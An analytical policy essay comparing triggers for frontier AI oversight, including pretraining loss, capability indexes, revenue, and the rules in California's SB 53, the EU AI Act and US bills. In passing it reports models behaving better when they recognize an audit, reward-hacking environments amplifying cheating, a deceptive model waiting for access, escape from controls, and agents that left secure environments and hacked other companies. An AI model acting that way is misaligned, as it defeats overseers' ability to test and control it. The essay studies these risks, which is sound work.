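GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

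The index may exaggerate the difference somewhat if it heavily weights programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning helps most, but the main point is hard to dispute. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve the same way and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with high loss may be capable too. This objection defeats a limit based on loss alone, but not necessarily the one Pachocki has in mind, since he also proposed "other measurements."

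**Gaming.** A developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the final product, for instance by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Kaplan argues that this would cost almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. A developer could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results. David Manheim, who wrote the LessWrong post, thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be fairly trivial.

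Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, because each company uses different text and different units. For example, Claude 1, from 2023, had a lower loss on Anthropic's scale (0.313) than OpenAI's far more capable internal model of November 2026 had on OpenAI's scale (0.732).

Losses per token are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 4 bits per token. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its loss is 2 bits per token, although it predicted the word no better. Manheim believes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make a simple limit per token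 unfair to Anthropic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy. Companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. An outside body could write one and keep it secret, but OpenAI currently tests on its own private code.

Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to make training riskier by pushing developers toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If one accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training can amplify the habit, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

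In support, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models, on which lower is better. They improve from the smallest model to the largest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. Results from four models at one company cannot show what would happen if developers substituted heavy reinforcement learning for pretraining.

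There is a risk on the other side too. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave chain-of-thought monitors less reasoning to check. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitors can improve along with the models. Neither company has shown which risk is greater. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Kaplan also worries that labs held back by a cap could use the time to find better ways to train, which is close to Stein-Perlman's objection.

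### What Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index to capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan would also include direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, so they could test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, according to 机器之心. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that the measures could support a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, a company that trained a new frontier model would wait for a period before using it to develop more powerful AI, to leave time for evaluation.

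This combination is better than loss alone because a developer would find it much harder to stay low on every measure while building a more capable model. It is also more complicated, because companies would have to agree on a threshold for each measure and on what happens when the measures conflict, as loss and the index did for GPT-4.5 and o3. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty because it could apply to every new frontier model without a precise score to trigger it.

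### What a general score adds to specific tests

A general score can rise because of an ability that nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a reason to pay attention when loss falls suddenly, but it also limits the measure's usefulness. A regulator who sees loss fall from 0.76 to 0.70 knows that a model has probably become more capable, but not whether it can now attack a power grid or only write better proofs.

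Unlike a biology or hacking test, a general capability score also doesn't indicate which safeguards a model needs. Two models could both score 185 on Anthropic's index even if only one could help an amateur make a virus.

General capability scores can also easily miss specialized models, just as a broad exposure index can miss rare skills. Real capability indexes are more complex than a plain average, but in a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a rise from 20% to 80% on one virology test would add only 1.5 points. A small model trained on dangerous biological data might never score near a general limit, and might not be tested on any of the benchmarks.

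General scores are more useful for deciding when to repeat the specific tests. A law could require a developer to run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations whenever a new model scored at least five points higher on an agreed index than the last model the developer had fully tested. By Anthropic's figures, its internal model of November 2026 was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, so the company would have had to test the model even if it had no plans to release it. An uncertain index would cause some false alarms, but each would lead only to an extra round of testing.

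A halting rule needs more justification, because a general limit would block useful abilities along with dangerous ones. The case for such a rule is stronger for loss of control than for biological weapons. A model's ability to plan, deceive and avoid monitoring probably depends more on general ability than on knowledge of any one field, and testers may not recognize every way it could escape control. Even then, the developer would need a way to show that it could safely continue. Pachocki's example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is a research goal, and no one has yet defined a test it would have to pass.

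## Does danger arrive before economic impact?

A developer can test a model before anyone buys it, while sales, layoffs and economic growth come later. The main argument against economic-value triggers is that this delay could be disastrous:

1. Some capabilities that could cause a catastrophe do not need wide adoption. One group with one copy of a model may be enough.
2. Adoption takes time, and economic effects follow adoption.
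3. A trigger is useful only if it fires before the harm.
4. For those capabilities, economic-value measures therefore fire too late.

The conclusion also assumes that adoption takes longer than an attacker needs to act, and that the developer has not already crossed the economic threshold by selling something else. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the measure and the developer.

### Two delays

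Kokotajlo makes the argument most fully in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Forecasters at the time often defined powerful AI by its effect on world output. Kokotajlo thought they should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen when a dangerous system takes over, when it finishes training, or earlier.

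Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays:

date of harm = date of the dangerous capability + time until it does harm

date of growth = date of the useful capability + time until it affects the economy

Suppose useful AI arrives in January 2027 and takes four years to show up in growth figures, while a dangerous capability arrives in January 2028 and takes six months to do harm. The harm would come in July 2028, two and a half years before the growth. If useful AI took only one year to affect the economy, the growth would come six months before the harm. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two dates to coincide has to explain why such different processes would produce their effects at the same time.

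Kokotajlo gives several reasons why harm might come before economic impact. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction might gladly pay that for a brilliant strategist. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems secret and never sell them. Speeding up the whole economy also requires new factories and products, but destroying things doesn't. He estimates that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably accelerate world growth.

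That last comparison is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, although world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that growth could come before the point of no return.

### The case for growth first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects visible economic growth before AI becomes dangerous. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, as quoted by AI Impacts, defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% recently.

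Christiano argues that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one. A worse version of extremely powerful AI would still be very useful, so companies would sell it, and the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already changed. He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception, which matters here because several of the harms in California's definition of catastrophic risk come from weapons.

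Even if Christiano is right, world growth would be a poor trigger for oversight. A regulator who waited for world output to double in four years would act only after the doubling was over. A lower threshold of 5% annual growth would have been met in 2021, when world output grew by about 6% as countries recovered from the pandemic.

The two views also overlap. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, weaker AI is very profitable and has alarmed everyone before dangerous AI appears, but economic output hasn't accelerated because deployment takes years. A measure that responds early in deployment, such as AI companies' sales, might still give a warning.

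### The case that risk follows adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Better models first have to become useful products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

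Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most risks, like most benefits, come from deploying AI. A capable system can do great damage only if it has power, and organizations normally give a system more power only after it has done well in less important jobs. In their example, if a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner shuts it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. On this view, economic impact is a reasonable guide to danger because both grow as people hand more decisions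 to AI.

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that announcing AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. Developers can train a model to do well on a test, but they cannot easily fake economic growth. However, Nadella was talking about whether AI delivers what its makers promise, not about when safety duties should begin.

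Test scores can mislead about danger too. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, which shows little about whether it could practice law. Danger also depends on whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. In a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that free software tools have for years outperformed people at finding certain flaws and have become a core part of cyber defense.

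In the same follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption, which is the point the timing argument depends on. Their case for slow change applies to labor markets. For misuse, they rely on society's ability to defend itself, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses.

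They therefore disagree with supporters of capability triggers mainly about the remedy. They argue that restricting a model gains a few months at most, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. But a few months can be enough time to fix a lot of software, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. A trigger could also require a developer to warn the makers of vulnerable software, which would support the defenses they want.

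### Which risks need adoption

| Risk | What has to happen first | Could economic effects give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group makes a pathogen | One user gets the model, materials and a laboratory | Probably not |
| Criminals carry out a major cyberattack | One group gets the model | Probably not |
| A government secretly uses AI to seize power | The government acquires or builds the model | No, if nobody sells it |
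| A model escapes or sabotages its developer's research | The developer uses it internally | Probably not |
| AI that runs hospitals or power grids fails widely | Many institutions adopt it | Yes |
| People gradually lose the ability to work without AI | Adoption spreads across the economy | Yes, though perhaps late |

Kokotajlo's premises fit the first four rows, and Narayanan and Kapoor's fit the last two. California's definition of catastrophic risk mostly concerns the kinds of harm in the first four rows. *AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI, so its argument does not cover armed forces using models in secret.

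The most contested row is the one about a model used inside the company that developed it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a badly behaved system to fail early tests. But a developer may give its newest model broad access to the company's code before any customer has tried the model, and a deceptive model might behave well until it had that access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with testing and monitoring. They may be right, but sales figures would not show whether the developer had solved it.

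### Adoption since early 2025

Surveys can show directly whether adoption is slow. The time horizon of the best public models rose roughly 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, but the economic figures at the end of that period were much more modest.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

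Comparing growth rates directly would be unfair, because a time horizon can keep doubling while a share cannot exceed 100%. If a quarter of businesses use AI, that figure can at most quadruple. McKinsey's result is stronger evidence because it had plenty of room to rise and didn't. However, a company that gained 0.1% in profit counts the same as one that gained 20%, so the result would not reflect growing benefits at companies that had already reported some.

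The surveys support the claim that adoption across the economy takes time. A trigger requiring half of businesses to use AI, or half of employees to use it daily, would not have fired by late 2026. Employment studies show no mass displacement of workers.

### The labs' revenue

Revenue at the leading labs has grown far faster than those surveys would suggest. The table shows Anthropic's published and reported quarterly figures.

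| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $787 million |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | more than $11.5 billion (preliminary) |
| July–September 2026 | $16.95 billion |

In August, Fortune (2026) reported three of these figures from documents for prospective investors. The third-quarter 2025 figure comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), and the latest figure comes from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

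This company's revenue rose about 21-fold in five quarters, an average of one doubling every 3.4 months. Time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, so its sales roughly kept pace with tested ability. This gives some support to Christiano's argument to Kokotajlo that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, which would let their effects appear sooner.

The surveys and the sales figures can both be right. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens customers use and a smaller part from subscriptions. A company that already uses AI can spend ten times as much on it without changing the share of businesses that use AI. At the latest quarterly rate, Anthropic's sales are also still only about $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of US output, and some of those sales are to customers abroad.

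When a company grows quickly, a revenue trigger can take effect in time. Anthropic sold more than $500 million worth of AI in the second quarter of 2025 alone, so it had crossed California's revenue threshold before 2026, early enough for that year's models. But once a company has crossed a fixed threshold, further growth does not change its status, and the threshold cannot be used to distinguish its dangerous models from its ordinary ones.

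Rules based on *changes* in revenue would avoid that problem, but revenue and capability can diverge for months. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. It had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. Yet GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September, and the company had an even stronger internal model by November. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) connects the stall to the newest model's weak reception, but weak demand for a model is not evidence that it is safe.

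Profit is even less informative. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss even as revenue rose. The Straits Times puts its spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A spending trigger would at least reflect what a lab intends to build.

A company's market value might give earlier warning than its sales. Kokotajlo agrees that the value of leading AI companies is a significantly better measure than world output, because investors pay for what they expect to happen. Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in December 2025, and Landymore puts it at $1.5 trillion when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. A threshold based on value could also cover a lab with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. But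 share prices also move with interest rates and investors' moods, an unlisted company may go many months without a new valuation, and a secret government project would have no valuation.

### Claude Mythos Preview and HAWK

All these measures can be checked against one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) first reported its existence in March 2026, after a data leak, and Anthropic announced it in April. The company at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they could find security weaknesses.

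Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave 11 outside partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, access to the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got the same access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which reduced what participants paid. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later expansion to about 150 more organizations. That was still a tiny market, and in late July the blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still described Mythos as unreleased.

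On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed that Claude had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would stay secure even against quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

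HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice if it could be found efficiently. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as big to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

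The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Several copies of the model worked together, and one of them developed the key idea after another dismissed it as infeasible. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organizing the project.

No one was using HAWK to protect real systems, and standards bodies publish candidates so that others can find their flaws. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. Still, the case shows that one organization with the right model could find in days a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. The same ability could be very dangerous if someone used it to find a flaw in a widely used scheme and kept the flaw secret.

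| Economic measure | What it would have shown in late July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total revenue | More than $11.5 billion in the latest quarter, far above California's threshold |
| Revenue from Mythos Preview | Little; all $100 million in credits would equal less than 1% of that quarter's revenue |
| Profit | A projected $559 million for the quarter |
| Task exposure | Almost no change, because few people are cryptographers |
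| Job displacement | No known losses |
| US economic output | No visible effect; $100,000 is about one 300-millionth of it |

At the rate of profit reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic would need about 45 years to earn the $100 billion in OpenAI's reported profit test. Job figures could even have moved in the wrong direction. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying the result.

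Anthropic's total revenue put it in California's upper tier, but only because of its earlier products, so a new lab with the same model and no sales would have been in the lower tier. The Next Web gives Mythos some credit for Anthropic's growth, and Mythos may have drawn customers to other Claude models. Anthropic also released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, in June. Some of Mythos's value may therefore have appeared in company-wide sales, but a regulator could not have separated it from ordinary demand for coding help.

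Capability tests did better, but they also had gaps. The British government's tests had shown Mythos Preview's hacking skills more than three months before the HAWK announcement, but they did not cover the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic and its academic partners released CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark which does cover it, only when they released the results.

The result also depended on how much effort the testers made. In the first attempts at AES, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find and did little serious work. After a few short messages told it to look for something new, it worked for three days and found the central idea. A tester who stopped after those first attempts would have recorded a failure.

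### Economic value without danger

Economic measures can also rise when danger does not. Landymore notes that OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that its advertising business was growing quickly. If the company shows twice as many advertisements beside the same chatbot's answers, its revenue rises but the model gains no new abilities. A lab's revenue could also rise if it stopped training models and sold its existing one to ten times as many customers.

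Gaining customers can increase risk if a model is already dangerous, because some of them may be attackers, but not if the model can only translate documents. A revenue rule would treat customer growth the same way in both cases.

The same error could occur across a whole economy. In the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, businesses slowly learn to use AI well, people keep control of it, and output rises. A rule that halted development when growth reached Nadella's 10% would stop progress just as people were gaining the most from it. Even a rule that only added safety tests could do some harm if it applied to every AI product, because hospitals and small firms would wait longer for tools that had never posed a catastrophic risk.

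## Combining economic and capability triggers

A law that combines economic-value and capability measures can impose a duty on developers that exceed both thresholds, or on those that exceed either one. It can also use a measure that is easy to apply to decide which developers need closer testing.

Whether a rule requires both triggers or only one affects when a duty starts as well as which companies it covers. Suppose a startup finishes a dangerous model in March and passes a revenue threshold the following January. The duty would start in January if the rule required both a worrying test result and high revenue, but in March if either were enough.

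### How the errors combine

Suppose, for illustration, that a revenue threshold misses 30% of dangerous developers and testing misses 20%. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so a developer missed by one measure is no more or less likely to be missed by the other.

Suppose one measure catches 70% of dangerous developers, the other catches 80%, and their misses are independent. A law that applies only to developers who cross both thresholds catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of dangerous developers and misses 44%. If crossing either threshold is enough, the law misses only the 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% that both measures miss.

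Requiring both triggers does, however, produce fewer false alarms than accepting either. If the revenue trigger flags 5% of harmless developers and the testing trigger flags 10%, again independently, a rule requiring both would flag 0.5% of them (0.05 × 0.10), and a rule accepting either would flag 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90).

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers flagged |
|---|---|---|
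| Revenue alone | 30% | 5% |
| Testing alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both required | 44% | 0.5% |
| Either sufficient | 6% | 14.5% |

Adding a capability test to a revenue rule therefore makes the rule worse at catching dangerous developers if the law requires both.

The extra false alarms matter more when the duty is expensive. In an industry with 10 dangerous developers and 200 harmless ones, switching from requiring both measures to accepting either would catch about four more dangerous developers and wrongly flag 28 more harmless ones. If the duty is a filing that costs each developer $50,000, those false alarms waste $1.4 million, a small price for catching the extra dangerous developers. If it is a release ban that costs each developer $500 million, they waste $14 billion. A legislature could sensibly require the filing when either measure is met and impose the ban only when both are.

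### When both measures miss the same developers

Economic and capability triggers probably don't fail independently, because the same secrecy can defeat both. If a lab sells nothing and keeps its model in-house, it has no revenue to count, and outsiders can't test the model.

Suppose one measure misses 30% of dangerous developers, the other misses 20%, and x is the share that both miss. A rule that triggers oversight when either measure is met then misses x, and a rule that requires both misses 30% + 20% − x.

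| Overlap between the misses | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% missed | 0% missed |
| Independent | 44% missed | 6% missed |
| Revenue misses every developer that testing misses | 30% missed | 20% missed |

If testing catches every dangerous developer that the revenue threshold catches, accepting either threshold catches no more of them than testing alone. If testing also wrongly flags every harmless developer that revenue does, requiring both thresholds flags 5% of harmless developers, while accepting either flags 10%.

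A capability test therefore works best alongside a measure that fails for different reasons. Research spending is a better choice than revenue, because a secretive lab still has to pay for chips and staff. Training compute is also better than revenue, because a cloud provider might be able to confirm it without seeing the model.

### A cheap filter before the tests

Using an economic filter followed by capability tests covers the same developers as requiring both triggers, because a developer faces the final duty only if it passes through the filter and then gets a worrying test result. With the revenue threshold above as the filter, the system would still miss 44% of dangerous developers. The filter would reduce testing, however, since regulators would examine only about 17 of the 210 developers.

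The solution is a much looser filter. Suppose it misses 5% of dangerous developers and sends 40% of harmless ones on to testing. After testing, the system misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% of dangerous developers and wrongly flags 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of harmless ones. Regulators test about 90 developers, fewer than half as many as if they tested everyone, and the share of dangerous developers missed is four percentage points higher.

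That saving matters because qualified testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. A filter also provides a legal basis for requiring a developer to test its models, which weakens the developer's incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities.

### California's two conditions and their yearly review

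SB 53 requires both high compute and high revenue for most of its duties, with compute standing in for a capability measure.

Rules that require a company to meet several conditions at once can be easy to escape. A proposed California initiative, *AI Worker Protection*, defines a frontier AI company as one "satisfying all of the following" conditions. One is having in California either its main site for frontier research or at least 100 people who mainly work on frontier AI. However capable its models were, a company could avoid the rules by moving its main site to Nevada and keeping only 99 such people in California.

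SB 53's yearly review could correct its thresholds, but the California Department of Technology must follow the purpose the statute gives each definition when it recommends changes. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, so the department could propose a capability measure for that definition. "Large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. The department could replace revenue with research spending there, but a test for dangerous skills would be a poor fit because it doesn't measure a developer's resources.

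The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards and adopt a federal definition where it suits the law's purposes. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, listed no recommendations when it was filed in August 2026, before the January 1 deadline.

The recommendations will not change the law by themselves. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. The California Assembly analysis lists this change and the exclusion of all models below the compute threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

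In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade legislators often enough. It cites an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every 16 months. The department stopped taking comments in June 2026, and a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months later. At the 16-month rate, a developer could by then match a June 2026 model with less than half the compute, or with less than a quarter at the nine-month doubling time from other research.

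California may not wait for the review. In November, a separate group of experts and officials proposed much broader rules, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposal, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" have no trigger, so the state would need to exempt small projects such as a hobbyist's spam filter. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January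 Action* (2026).

How California settles these questions will probably matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It says that acting too soon can lock in bad rules but waiting leaves people exposed, and it proposes using SB 53 to gather evidence for later laws. That is a good argument for a broad trigger on reporting duties, because a state learns nothing from developers that don't have to report.

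### Two routes in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's law, a general-purpose model can be classed as having "systemic risk" in either of two ways. In both cases, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

One route is a presumption based on compute, which applies above 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

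The other route is designation. The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- inputs, such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the computation;
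- capabilities, including results on benchmarks, autonomy, and the ability to learn new tasks;
- reach, including the number of registered users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the closest the Act comes to an economic-value trigger, but reaching that number does not automatically classify the model. The Commission still has to consider all the criteria, and the annex assigns them no weights.

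*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) notes that California's and New York's laws lack an explicit power like the European Commission's to designate models below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1's estimated training compute, for example, is below both the EU's threshold and California's. If tests showed that such a model matched the best ones, the Commission could designate it, while California would have to change its law.

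Designation can also cover a model with few customers, because capability is a separate criterion. A model used only inside the company is a harder case. *Beyond Training* cites legal research finding that the Act applies to internally used AI with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to internal use.

The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Its reported activity since then has concerned developers' conduct more than classification. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.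 Both companies' leading models almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP, so these cases would provide little evidence of how the Commission would use designation.

### Several sufficient thresholds

Brundage and colleagues consider the same problem for outside audits. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold moves with the technology, so legislatures don't have to keep updating a number. But it would cover very few systems if progress slowed, because few would outperform the best system of a year earlier, and many more if progress sped up.

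They accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also admit that their own definition would miss a specialized system with dangerous skills but low general scores. As one remedy, they suggest several thresholds, any one of which would trigger oversight, with one for general capability and others for particular areas of risk.

Each added threshold causes more false alarms. Four independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless developers would together flag 18.5% of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore discuss "triaging", in which technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

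In the earlier example, if regulators exempted nine out of ten harmless developers that the "either" rule flags, but also mistakenly exempted one in 20 of the dangerous ones, the share of harmless developers under the duty would fall from 14.5% to about 1.5%. The share of dangerous developers missed would rise from 6% to about 11%. Both figures are well below the errors of testing alone. The result depends on regulators being good at telling harmless developers from dangerous ones, and a developer that has hidden its best model will look harmless to them too.

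Capability can also determine how deep an audit goes. Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of assurance as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the next level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They warn that a threshold creating too much demand for audits could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

### Triggers in current US proposals

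Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main frontier AI bill before Congress, in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of the broader Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements for audits, incident reports and risk management vary with the developer's size. Obernolte says the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

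The bill therefore has a mixed trigger, in which the model determines whether the bill applies and the developer's size determines how much the developer must do. Size tiers can protect startups, but if they depend on sales they will have the same blind spot as California's upper tier. The House had not passed any such bill by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

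Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has a much narrower trigger for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. This is a capability-based trigger because the dollar figure measures harm rather than what AI earns.

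The word "imminent" could delay the trigger. A test can show that a model would help a beginner make a virus, but not that anyone is about to try, so on a strict reading the government might have to wait for evidence of a plot. California's definition of catastrophic risk instead requires a "foreseeable and material" risk.

The procedure would add further delay. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not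 tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the text did not include everything the company wanted, and that some ideas, including those about pacing development, were too new to have become legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

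The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also uses a capability trigger, but it would prohibit the systems that meet it, which are superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A broad list of traits would make sense for deciding which systems to test, but a ban would need a precise definition of each trait, because a harmless project could be ended if its system were wrongly flagged.

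| Rule or proposal | What starts its main duties or powers | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
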